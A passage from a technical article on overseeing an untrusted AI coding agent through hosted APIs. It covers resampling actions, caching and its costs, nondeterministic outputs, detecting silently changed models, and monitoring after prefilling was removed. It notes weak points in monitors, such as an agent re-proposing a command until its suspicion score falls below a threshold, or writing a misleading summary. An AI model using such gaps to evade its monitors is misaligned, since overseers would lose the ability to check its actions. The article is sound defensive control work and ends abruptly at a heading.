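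Anthropic's check for edited histories catches some of these differences, because it covers the system prompt, tools and messages before each reasoning block. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2, but only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models. By default, batch jobs drop the affected blocks and continue, so an overseer who sends draws in a batch should set the option that makes a mismatch return an error.

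A request can pass this check and still have a different context. The check ignores settings such as reasoning effort, and it allows the caller to remove reasoning blocks from the start of the history. It also can't cover the latest tool result, which comes after the last reasoning block.

The usage figures in each response provide a stricter test, because they show how many input tokens came from a cache. With prompt caching, the server keeps its processed version of a request's beginning for a few minutes and reuses it if the next request begins identically. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that a match requires identical text and images, that dropping a reasoning block breaks the match from that point on, and that changing the effort setting can also break it. If nearly all of a 60,000-token context came from the cache, the history was almost certainly the same. A low number proves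 little, because the cached copy may have expired.

### Where the overseer can start again

The company can restart the job before any of its 40 steps, but not partway through a step. If it resends the first 16 steps, the model generates both new hidden reasoning and a new tool call for step 17. Because the reasoning is encrypted and the API doesn't allow prefilling, the company can't keep the original reasoning and resample only the tool call.

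The draws therefore show what the agent does when it reasons through the step again. If the original reasoning became unusual in its third sentence, resampling may show that the resulting command is rare, but it can't show where the reasoning became unusual.

### Reasoning tied to an account or a model

An independent auditor is less able than the company to reproduce an agent's context. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can be used only by the account that created them or an account linked to it. An auditor who replays the company's transcripts from an unrelated account therefore gets plausible samples, but from an agent without its earlier reasoning.

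The auditor could work through the company's own account or another account in the same parent organization, since Anthropic links those automatically. Either way, the auditor depends on the company for access. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 aren't on Anthropic's list, so an agent running on either would be easier to audit from outside.

Reasoning blocks are also tied to models. Anthropic announced at Fable 5.1's launch that the model's blocks work with Fable 5.1 or a newer model. A conversation that moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 loses the blocks that Fable 5.2 produced. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation that moves to Fable 5.2 keeps its earlier reasoning. The company could therefore replay an old Fable 5.1 job on Fable 5.2 with the reasoning intact, but the samples would show Fable 5.2's behavior. Once a provider retires a model completely, nobody outside the provider can reproduce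 its contexts.

A request can also go to a different model from the one the company chose for it. Fable 5.2's safeguards send many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and API customers set up this fallback themselves. An agent that patches security holes might well trigger it, and then some of the five draws could come from an Opus model. The company should log the model named in each response and set aside draws from any model it didn't choose.

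### Conversations and summaries on the provider's servers

A conversation stored by the provider saves bandwidth but makes a poor record for an overseer. In November, Anthropic introduced message threads, a beta feature in which the server holds the conversation and the caller sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If the agent starts a test suite that takes six minutes, the thread will expire before the results are ready, so the company running the agent still needs its own full copy of the conversation.

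OpenAI's stored responses are more useful, because five requests that name the same earlier response give five samples from the same point. The conversation object is less suitable because OpenAI keeps the items of every response attached to it, so a second sample through the same object would probably include the first one in its context.

Both providers offer compaction, in which the server replaces older turns with a summary when the conversation gets too long. Anthropic's check allows this and afterward covers only the history from the latest summary onward. Because a model writes the summary, resending the request that triggered it may produce a different one. The overseer should therefore save the summary the agent received and resample from there.

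The company can also write the summary itself and start a new conversation from it, with no earlier turns or reasoning blocks. Anthropic recommends this over more elaborate schemes and reports that it performs about as well for most workloads. It also helps an overseer, because the new conversation starts as plain text, which an auditor can send from any account to any model. This works only until the agent's next reply, which adds a new sealed block. The summary also has to be accurate, and if the untrusted model wrote it, a monitor should compare it with the full record.

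### Sampling an action and carrying it out

A proposed command is only text until the company's program runs it, so the overseer can collect ten installation commands at step 17 and compare the addresses they use without installing anything.

Commands run one after another don't start from the same state. The first installation adds files and may change the project's list of dependencies, so the second command might only report that the package is already there. Some effects can't be undone, such as publishing a release, sending an email, or passing a password to an outside server. In the live environment, the company should therefore carry out one action per step and treat the other proposed actions as evidence.

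Comparing the text isn't always enough. The overseer needs a copy of the environment to find out what an unfamiliar package does when it runs, or whether a harmless-looking action prepares for a harmful one five steps later. The overseer also needs a copy to resample from step 12 and follow the agent to step 17, because each new action requires a real tool result. Recorded results work only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before.

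To make such copies, the company can save the state of the agent's container or virtual machine before each step and restore it once per branch. It also has to copy databases and other internal services. It usually can't copy third-party services, such as a public package registry, so it has to block or simulate them. A branch that calls a simulated service no longer tests quite the same situation.

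The computing time is cheap. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists hosted code execution at $0.05 per container-hour after a free monthly allowance, so running five copies for an hour would cost 25 cents. The company's own machines may cost more or less, but the engineering work to make an environment restorable will probably cost far more than either.

### What the draws cost

Drawing five extra samples at each of 40 steps takes 200 requests. If the context averages 60,000 tokens, that is 12 million input tokens. With Claude Fable 5.1, those tokens cost $120 at $10 per million, or $3 if they are all read from the cache at $0.25 per million. The sampled tool calls, at 600 output tokens each and $50 per million, cost another $6.

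Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper, at $8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. The table also assumes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per draw.

| Cost of 200 draws | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $120 | $96 |
| Input read from the cache | $3 | $2.40 |
| Tool calls, 600 tokens each | $6 | $4.80 |
| Hidden reasoning, 1,000 tokens each | $10 | $8 |
| Total with caching | $19 | $15.20 |

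The reasoning figure is the least certain, since a hard step could take many times as much. The company can't estimate it from the visible text, because customers see only a summary of the reasoning but pay for all of it, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers the Claude 4 models. Reasoning from earlier steps also counts as input, so the 60,000 tokens have to include it.

The totals leave out cache writes, which cost $10 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. If the context grows from 10,000 to 110,000 tokens over the job, the agent's own requests write all of it once, for $1.10. Draws that follow immediately can reuse those entries. But Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, so an oversight team with its own workspace would pay about a dollar per job for its own writes, which seems a reasonable price for that separation.

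On these assumptions, the agent's own 40 requests cost about $4 per job, so five draws at every step raise the model bill almost fivefold. For 100 jobs a day, the draws would cost $1,520 a day. Resampling only the 40 actions a day that the reviewer will read costs $15 if their contexts are still in the cache and $39 if they aren't. Taking 60 draws for each of those actions would cost about $180 a day and would be likely to reveal a behaviour that occurs 5 percent of the time.

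Following the draws to the end of the job costs much more. If the overseer does this for the five draws at step 17, each in a separate environment, the agent makes 115 more requests, which cost about $12. Doing it at every step would take 3,900 requests and cost around $400, a hundred times as much as the job itself.

Reviews that can wait cost less because Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, which it processes without promising an immediate answer. The discount also applies to cached input, but requests in a batch may run at the same time, so some draws may miss the cached context.

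### Delay and rate limits

Holding each action until the extra draws arrive slows the job down. The five draws can run in parallel, but if they take 20 seconds, checking all 40 steps adds more than 13 minutes. The company can avoid most of this delay by holding only the actions that the monitor scores as suspicious. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price.

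The order of requests affects the cost. A cached context becomes available only when the first response starts, so if the cache has expired, five simultaneous requests would each process all 60,000 tokens and cost about $3.30 in total instead of $0.97. To avoid this, the overseer can wait for the first response to start before sending the rest, or begin with a request that has an output limit of zero, which fills the cache without generating a reply. Resampling a whole job later costs less if the overseer works from the first step to the last, because caching a long request doesn't automatically create entries for its shorter prefixes.

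By default, the cache lasts five minutes from the start of a request. If the agent takes four minutes to reply at step 17, the monitor and the overseer have one minute left to decide whether to draw more samples. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but its higher write price would add $66 a day across 100 jobs. Rebuilding the context for 40 flagged actions costs $24, so the longer cache saves money only if the company resamples more often.

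Caching also helps with rate limits, the provider's caps on how much a customer can send. Making five draws at every step of 100 jobs takes 1.2 billion input tokens a day, or 2.5 million a minute over eight hours. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives an example of a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute. Only uncached tokens count toward the limit, so this customer could make all the draws with caching, but without it the draws would exceed the limit even before counting the agents' own requests.

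Anthropic may still reject requests when usage rises sharply, as it does when a monitor flags many actions at once and the overseer requests 60 draws of each. The company's program should then keep the actions on hold and try again later. If it let actions through whenever the draws failed, they would go unchecked at the times when the monitor flagged the most.

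## Can a hosted model be made to repeat itself?

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on getting the same reply twice, even from identical requests with the temperature at zero. Neither company offers a dependable seed, and a seed would remove only part of the variation. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can get exact repeats, but the model usually runs considerably slower. The lack of exact repeats matters little for resampling, which needs fresh draws anyway. It is a bigger problem for resampling if the provider changes the model without changing its name.

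### What a seed fixes

The software draws each token using a number from a random number generator, and the seed determines the sequence of those numbers. In the earlier example, "passed" has a probability of 0.70, "failed" 0.20 and "finished" 0.10. The software can give "passed" the range from 0 to 0.70, "failed" the range from 0.70 to 0.90, and "finished" the rest. If the seed produces 0.695, the model writes "passed". But if the probability of "passed" comes out as 0.694 on the next request, the same seed still produces 0.695, which now falls in the range for "failed".

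The seed fixes the random numbers used to pick each token, but not the tokens' probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the seed has no effect.

The random numbers used for a request also have to stay the same regardless of what other requests the server is processing. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and ordinary sampling software may give a request different random numbers depending on the rest of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang computes the random numbers from each request's own seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities always give the same token.

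### From a rounding error to a different reply

The probabilities vary because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so the order of addition affects its results slightly.

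The order of addition depends on the batch size. When a graphics processor (GPU) has only a few requests to work on, it may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. With more requests, it can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a server gives the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests. A customer can't arrange this, because the set includes other customers' requests. The paper disputes the usual explanation for varying outputs, which is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time.

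The server can also vary the calculation by processing a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or by reusing a cached context instead of computing it again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's raw output numbers with and without a cached context, using the open-source server vLLM in its default mode. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 3 of 14 pairs matched exactly. An overseer who samples from a cached context to save money may therefore get very slightly different probabilities than without the cache.

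These differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, so the model wrote "have" instead. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two replies can diverge from there.

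### How often identical requests diverge

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

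Reasoning models have more chances to diverge because they write much more. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They also varied the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit FP32 keeps about seven.

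DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging replies to over 90 percent of the problems in one mathematics collection with BF16, and to 2.2 percent with FP32. On the 30 problems of a harder competition, its accuracy across the 12 combinations had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its replies to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16. For Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason before answering, the BF16 standard deviations were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

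FP32 needs twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in BF16 and converting each part to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent. Changing the format partway through a study would also cause replies to differ. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that 49 to 100 percent of temperature-zero replies differed between formats.

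The models in the 12-way test had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and customers can't see how a commercial provider batches requests or which formats it uses. Still, an agent that reasons at length before each of 40 steps is unlikely to repeat a whole job exactly on an ordinary server.

### Deterministic serving and its price

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant method, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The method is slower because the GPU can no longer split up each batch in whatever way is fastest. The table converts the published slowdowns to a common measure.

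| Source | Test | Share of normal throughput kept |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | 1,000 short replies from Qwen3 8B | 62% |
| LMSYS, 2025 | 256 requests to Qwen3 8B, average of six tests | about 74% |
| *LLM-42*, 2026 | 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable reply | 44% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Three large models, worst case | 26% |

*LLM-42* (2026) matters most for shared servers, where one customer's request for a repeatable reply previously slowed down everyone else in the batch. The system generates text at full speed, periodically checks it with a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if the check fails.

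*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the GPU always splits the work in the same way. One generation step for a batch of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the batch-invariant method and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun's advantage over the batch-invariant method disappears on a server with few requests, where most of the batch is padding. The check that replies were identical used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens per prompt.

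A deterministic mode can pass one test of repeatability and fail another. LMSYS got only one distinct reply in each test of SGLang's deterministic mode, but up to 18 in 50 trials without it. Qin and colleagues later compared the raw numbers the model produced while generating a reply with those it produced when they sent the same reply back as input. For Llama 3.1 8B, one version of SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons, while another version and both versions of vLLM's mode matched every time. For Gemma 3 4B, the best of the four matched in half of the comparisons.

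An overseer who replays an agent's job creates this situation. During the original job, the server may still have the calculations it made as the model wrote its earlier steps. In the replay, the server receives those steps as input and calculates them again. A mismatch between the two sets of calculations doesn't always change the text, but the company should test this case before relying on a deterministic mode.

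Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, and proved mathematically that its output doesn't depend on batching or caching. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It finished agent-like sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

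None of these systems guarantees the same output after a change of hardware or software, so the company has to record both. It also has to run the original job in deterministic mode, because replaying an ordinary job in that mode gives a repeatable reply that may differ from the one the agent acted on. Any work the company might later want to replay therefore runs more slowly.

### Exact replay and independent draws

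Exact replay helps auditors check records. If the company runs an open-weight agent deterministically and a replay produces the logged shell command, an auditor has good evidence that the model wrote that command and that nobody altered the log. On an ordinary hosted API, a failed replay is almost no evidence of tampering, because the same request often produces a different response anyway. The company therefore has to treat the saved request and response as the record and protect them from tampering.

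Exact replay also helps with controlled comparisons. Suppose the overseer deletes an old setup guide from the agent's context to see whether it led to the suspicious installation. If the unedited request always gives the same reply, any difference must come from the edit. But when two next tokens are almost equally likely, even an irrelevant change of wording can switch which one the model picks and so change the rest of the reply. The overseer therefore needs to sample each version many times to tell whether deleting the guide changes how often the agent makes the bad choice.

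Estimating that rate requires independent draws, and a fixed seed would prevent them on a deterministic server. On an ordinary server, requests with the same seed may give several different replies, which is more misleading than identical replies because it looks like real sampling. In the Feynman test, rounding was enough to change which of two tokens the model chose, so the two must have been almost equally likely. At temperature 1, they would have appeared about equally often, but at temperature zero the split was 992 to 8, which reflects conditions on the server much more than the model's probabilities.

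A company that controls the seed can make independent draws and still replay any of them by using a different seed for each draw and recording every seed.

Without seeds, averaging over many draws works well enough. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, repeating the test, and reporting error bars. In BF16, increasing the number of runs on the competition problems from 16 to 64 reduced the spread of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy across server configurations from 1.7 to 0.4 points. When an overseer estimates a 5 percent rate from 60 draws, sampling error will usually be far larger than any effect of rounding.

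### Noise in the suspicion score

Log-probabilities vary for the same reasons, even though reading them involves no random draw. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" for two weeks and found that the log-probability of each possible next token fluctuated around an average.

In a review queue, this noise only reorders actions with nearly equal suspicion scores. It matters more if the company's program blocks every action above a fixed threshold. An agent whose command scores just above the threshold could propose it again and get a score just below it. The program should therefore use the highest score that a command has received in the same context. The company should also save the score it acted on for later audits, because scoring the command again may not give the same number.

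### Detecting a change behind the same name

Random noise averages out over many requests, but a change to the model shifts the average. Even a small change can do this. For example, a provider might fine-tune the model further, or quantize it (store its parameters in a less precise number format) to save money.

Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes by comparing average log-probabilities. They send "x" ten times in each of two periods, ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. If a_i and b_i are token i's averages in the two periods and m is the number of tokens, the difference is

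S = (1/m) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

To check whether S is larger than noise would produce, the test repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recalculates S each time. If the real grouping gives a larger S than 95 percent of the shuffles, the model has probably changed.

The study tested this on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared it with two tests that use only text output. One consists of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, model equality testing, compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUROC measures how well each test separated altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost is for one round of prompts every hour at the study's GPT-4.1 prices.

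| Test | What the API must return | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two tests overlap, so the clearest advantage of using log-probabilities is the lower price. Log-probabilities were also much better for finding small changes, in some cases a single step of fine-tuning. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the parameters very little.

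Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected fixed parameters. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The test can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software.

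The survey found no changes in 19 models served by OpenAI, but it counted only large shifts, at least 12 standard deviations above a model's usual variation. An update as small as those in the laboratory tests could have gone unreported.

### When the API returns only text

Customers of Claude and of OpenAI's strongest models can't use log-probability tracking. A rough substitute is to find a short question that the model answers "yes" about half the time and ask it repeatedly every week. By the formula for comparing votes, detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent takes about 196 answers in each period, and detecting one from 50 to 52 percent takes about 5,000.

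The algebra test is more sensitive but harder to run on recent models. To keep the answers stable, Chauvin and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which recent Claude models don't allow. They also limited each answer to five tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, asking the 100 questions once a day would cost about $38 a year if the model answered immediately, and about $1,500 a year if it used 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per question. The test compares ten rounds of answers with ten others, so running one round a day would take ten days to collect a full set after a change.

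Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how well an outsider can detect a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, and accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had been about 98 percent accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because the answers usually gave only the model's family and developer, and a hidden instruction could make them false.

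Model equality testing detected quantization in small models less than 20 percent of the time. It worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but only if most of the replies came from a quantized copy. When 20 percent did, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and send those to the real model. Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities stronger evidence where they are available. They also suggest secure hardware that can prove which model ran, but only the provider can install it.

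These tests also need a reference for comparison. The auditor can run a genuine copy of an open-weight model, but with a closed model the company can only compare the API's current answers with earlier ones, so the company has to start collecting answers before it suspects a problem. Its test set should include some saved agent steps, since a change that affects shell commands may not show up in answers to algebra problems.

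The company can also plan comparisons so that an unnoticed change distorts them less. To measure how often the agent makes the bad installation with and without the setup guide, the company should alternate the two kinds of request instead of finishing one before starting the other. An update halfway through then affects both groups about equally, and the company won't mistake it for an effect of the guide.

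## What is lost when the API refuses prefilling?

Without prefilling, an overseer can still get an answer in a fixed format, but can't make the model continue from text it didn't write. Most monitors need only the fixed format, so they lose little. But an overseer who wants to correct an agent's half-finished action, or restart a reply from the middle, has no real substitute for prefilling on the newest Claude models.

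### Supplying the first words of a reply

Before a chat model reads a conversation, the server turns the messages into one sequence of tokens. A fixed pattern called the chat template puts a marker before each message to show whose turn it is, and another after it to end the turn. After the last message, the template normally adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. When the caller prefills the reply, the server puts the caller's text after that marker and leaves the turn open so the model can continue it. The model computes the next token the same way whether it or the caller wrote the earlier ones.

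If c is the conversation, a the beginning of a reply and b the rest, then

P(a, b | c) = P(a | c) × P(b | c, a)

Prefilling lets the overseer fix the beginning of a response and sample only the rest, whereas ordinary sampling generates both. The overseer can therefore study what follows a beginning that the model would almost never write by itself.

Anthropic's guide to the old feature, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, gives a harmless example. The request contains a user message, "What is your favorite color?", and an unfinished assistant message. The assistant message says that the assistant has no favorite color but would pick green, and it ends at the word "because". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reply would continue from that word with a reason for choosing green.

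The same request to a current model fails with a 400 (bad request) error. The error message includes "The conversation must end with a user message," according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. A user in *Discourse AI*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, reported this error after moving a working bot from Claude 4.5 to 4.6.

Even when Anthropic offered prefilling, it worked only with extended thinking off, so a caller had to choose between prefilling a reply and letting the model reason first. A prefill also couldn't end with a space. In most vocabularies, the space is part of the next word's token, so after "Verdict:" a model writes " yes" as a single token. A monitor that uses log-probabilities therefore has to count " yes" as well as "yes".

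### What an overseer could do with it

Prefilling can make a monitor's verdict the first token it generates. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* combines a prefill with an output limit of one token to get a single multiple-choice answer. A monitor could work the same way, with the company's program supplying "Verdict:" and the model adding "yes" or "no". The program then doesn't have to skip an introduction to find the verdict, and if the API returns log-probabilities, it can read the score from that first token.

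Claude's API has never returned log-probabilities, but votes would still be cheap if each answer were a single token. At Fable 5.2's output price, the 1,900 votes in the earlier example would cost about 8 cents at one token each, or about $76 with 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each vote. Neither figure includes the cost of input tokens.

An overseer could also use prefilling to correct an action before the agent finishes it. Suppose the company's agent writes its commands as ordinary text, and at step 17 the program stops it just after it writes the unknown address. The program replaces the address with that of the company's own package server and sends the corrected beginning back as a prefill. The agent then adds the package name, version and options, which only it has worked out. The article that O'Reilly reprinted lists this ability to regenerate only the wrong part of an answer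 among the losses. It also links the ability to speculative rejection, which approximates drawing many replies and keeping the best but uses less compute.

Developers probably used prefilling most often to keep Claude's output in a set format. Prefilling a single opening brace made Claude skip any introduction and start writing JSON, a structured format that programs can read, though the model could still break the format later.

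### What the official replacements restore

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests a replacement for each old use of prefilling. For controlling the format of a reply, it recommends structured outputs, which work better than prefilling did. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the developer sends a schema that lists the reply's fields and their permitted values, and the server compiles it into a grammar that limits which tokens the model can produce. The grammar applies to the whole reply, so the JSON is valid to the end unless the model refuses or reaches its output limit.

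Structured outputs also recover most of what prefilling provides for one-token verdicts. If the schema has a single field that permits only "yes" or "no", the grammar fixes almost everything before the value, so the verdict is the monitor's first real choice. If each answer is one token and the server samples at temperature 1, the share of "yes" answers over many requests should approach the suspicion score that log-probabilities would give.

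The grammar can also hide cases where the monitor fails to judge the command. If the monitor was about to refuse the question, log-probabilities would show that both answers had a very low probability. Under the grammar, the same monitor might answer "yes" half the time, which looks like real doubt about the command. A third permitted value, such as "cannot judge", would give the monitor another way to answer.

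Some details of the schema matter for a monitor:

- A schema can't set a minimum or maximum for a number, so the company has to list the permitted scores one by one.
- Required fields come out in the order in which the schema lists them, and optional ones follow. Putting the verdict first gets an immediate judgment, and putting an explanation first lets the monitor argue its way to one.
- A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, so Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead.
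- The model may change the capitalization of a permitted value, so the program should ignore case.

When the model refuses, its output may not follow the schema, but the API still returns a success code. Sonnet 5.5's safety classifiers for malware and exploit development can cause refusals, so the company's program should check for them and send the affected actions to the reviewer. According to the O'Reilly article, forcing a model to write JSON may also hurt its performance, so the company should compare both forms on its labelled examples.

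Strict tool schemas apply the same method to tool calls. The company could give its agent an installation tool whose "source" field permits only the company's server and one public registry, so the agent couldn't enter an unknown address there. This is a sensible precaution, but the company's program could reject calls with unknown addresses just as well, and an agent that also has a general shell tool could use that instead.

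To avoid unwanted introductions, Anthropic recommends telling the model in the system prompt to answer directly, and removing any introduction that still appears. This works for a monitor, because the program can look for the verdict between two tags and ask again if it finds none. But an untrusted agent may ignore the instruction.

Some developers used prefills to remind the model of its instructions in long conversations, and these reminders are easy to move elsewhere. Anthropic now offers a system message that applies only to the current turn and adds no tokens to later ones. A company could use one to remind its agent at every turn which package server it may use.

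### Continuing from a quotation

The replacement for continuing a reply is the weakest. Anthropic suggests quoting the end of the interrupted text in a user message and asking the model to continue from there. That's adequate when a network fault has cut off an essay. But the quoted text is now part of the user's turn, so the model starts a new reply and may repeat the last sentence, rephrase it, or contradict it. In the installation example, the agent could write the original address again.

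The program can check for this by comparing the new reply with the beginning it wanted. It could even do without the quotation, draw many replies from the original context, and keep only those that happen to begin with the right words. For a model that doesn't reason first, this gives the same distribution of continuations as prefilling, but at 1 / P(a | c) draws per usable reply. If the model gives each token of the beginning a probability of 0.9, the cost is

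| Length of the beginning | Draws per usable reply |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 8 |
| 50 tokens | 194 |
| 100 tokens | about 38,000 |

A corrected beginning is even harder to obtain this way, because the overseer has changed it to something the agent was unlikely to write. With hidden reasoning, the results also differ slightly in meaning from those of prefilling, because the method keeps only replies in which the model's reasoning led to those words, whereas prefilling would have inserted them regardless.

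### Forced tool calls and reasoning that comes first

Forced tool choice was a form of prefilling done by the server. According to Anthropic's guide to defining tools, the API prefills the assistant message to force the call, so the model can't write an explanation first even if the caller asks for one. A company that could no longer write its own prefills could therefore still get an immediate verdict by forcing a tool with a yes-or-no field. Haiku 5.5 still allows this, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* notes that the response then starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning.

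When a model refuses forced calls, the company has to deal with the reasoning another way. Opus 5.5 and the Fable models always have reasoning switched on, though they may skip it on easy questions. At high effort and above, Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply. Sonnet 5.5's "between_tools" setting turns off the reasoning before a reply, but only at high effort or below.

| Model | Reasoning before the reply | Forced tool call | Closest substitute for a one-token verdict |
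|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off unless the caller asks for it | Accepted | Prefilling itself |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On by default | Accepted | Forced call with a yes-or-no field |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | On by default, but the caller can turn it off | Refused | JSON output with "between_tools" |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Always on, but the model may skip it | Refused | JSON output at low effort |

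The last row is the least reliable. The monitor may reason about some commands and not others, so a set of votes could mix immediate judgments with ones reached after long reasoning. A company that needs quick, comparable verdicts should probably use Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 as its monitor.

Old monitor code can also fail without an error if a company removes the prefill from its request but keeps the one-token limit. The output limit covers hidden reasoning as well as text, so the reasoning can use up a small limit before the model writes a verdict. The company may then get a successful response that contains no text.

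### Where prefilling still works

Among hosted models, Haiku 4.5 still accepts a prefill with reasoning off. Groq, which hosts open-weight models, also supports prefilling. In *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters*, a thread on Groq's forum, a reply to a customer's request points to Groq's documentation on the feature. The customer answered that it "kind of works" but needs different code from other providers. The customer also said that most other providers of open-weight models accept the two settings in the thread's title, so a company that wants a hosted monitor should test those settings first.

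Both settings come from the software that companies use to run open-weight models themselves. The first, add_generation_prompt, controls whether the chat template opens a new assistant turn at the end. The second, continue_final_message, makes the model continue the last assistant message. In vLLM's request format, the first is on by default and the second is off, so a caller who wants to prefill has to reverse both. According to SGLang's description, the second setting works the same way there, with the server removing the final assistant message from the list and using its text as the start of the reply.

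A wrong setting may not produce an error. A GitHub user called fonfonya reported that one model server treated a half-written apology email as a finished message and started a new assistant turn after it. The caller then gets a fluent reply instead of the rest of the email.

Software between the company and the provider can have the same effect. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces that Agno, a framework for building agents, now adds a user message whenever a conversation for one of these models ends with an assistant message. The request then succeeds, which is what most developers want. But if an overseer meant the last message as a prefill, the model treats it as finished and writes a new reply, and the overseer sees no error.

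A simple way to test whether a server continues a prefill is to end the prefill in the middle of a word. If the supplied text is "The capital of France is Par", a server that continues it should return "is", while one that opens a new turn will probably return a whole sentence. The company should repeat the test after every update to its serving software or framework.

A company that hosts its own model can also prefill the model's reasoning, which is text in the assistant's turn like any other. According to the O'Reilly article, no major provider allows this. But the company has these options only for the model it hosts. An open-weight monitor can give one-token verdicts on a Claude agent's commands, but it can't make the Claude agent finish a corrected command. To do that, the company has to use an open-weight model as the agent and accept any resulting loss in the quality of the agent's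 work.

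## Can an overseer edit or replace an agent's action and let it continue?

An overseer can always stop an action that runs on the company's machines, and can usually run a safer one in its place. Changing the agent's record of what it did is harder. On the newest Claude models, if the company changes a step that later steps build on, the agent loses its hidden reasoning from those later steps. Anthropic's documentation doesn't cover what happens if the company changes a tool call before sending it back for the first time.

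Suppose the command at step 17 installs a package from an unknown address. The company's program can replace the command as soon as it arrives, so the original never runs or enters the history. A reviewer who discovers the command later, say after step 25, can change it in the history, but eight more steps already depend on that history. The program can also leave the command in the history and decline to run it.

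### What a reasoning block is tied to

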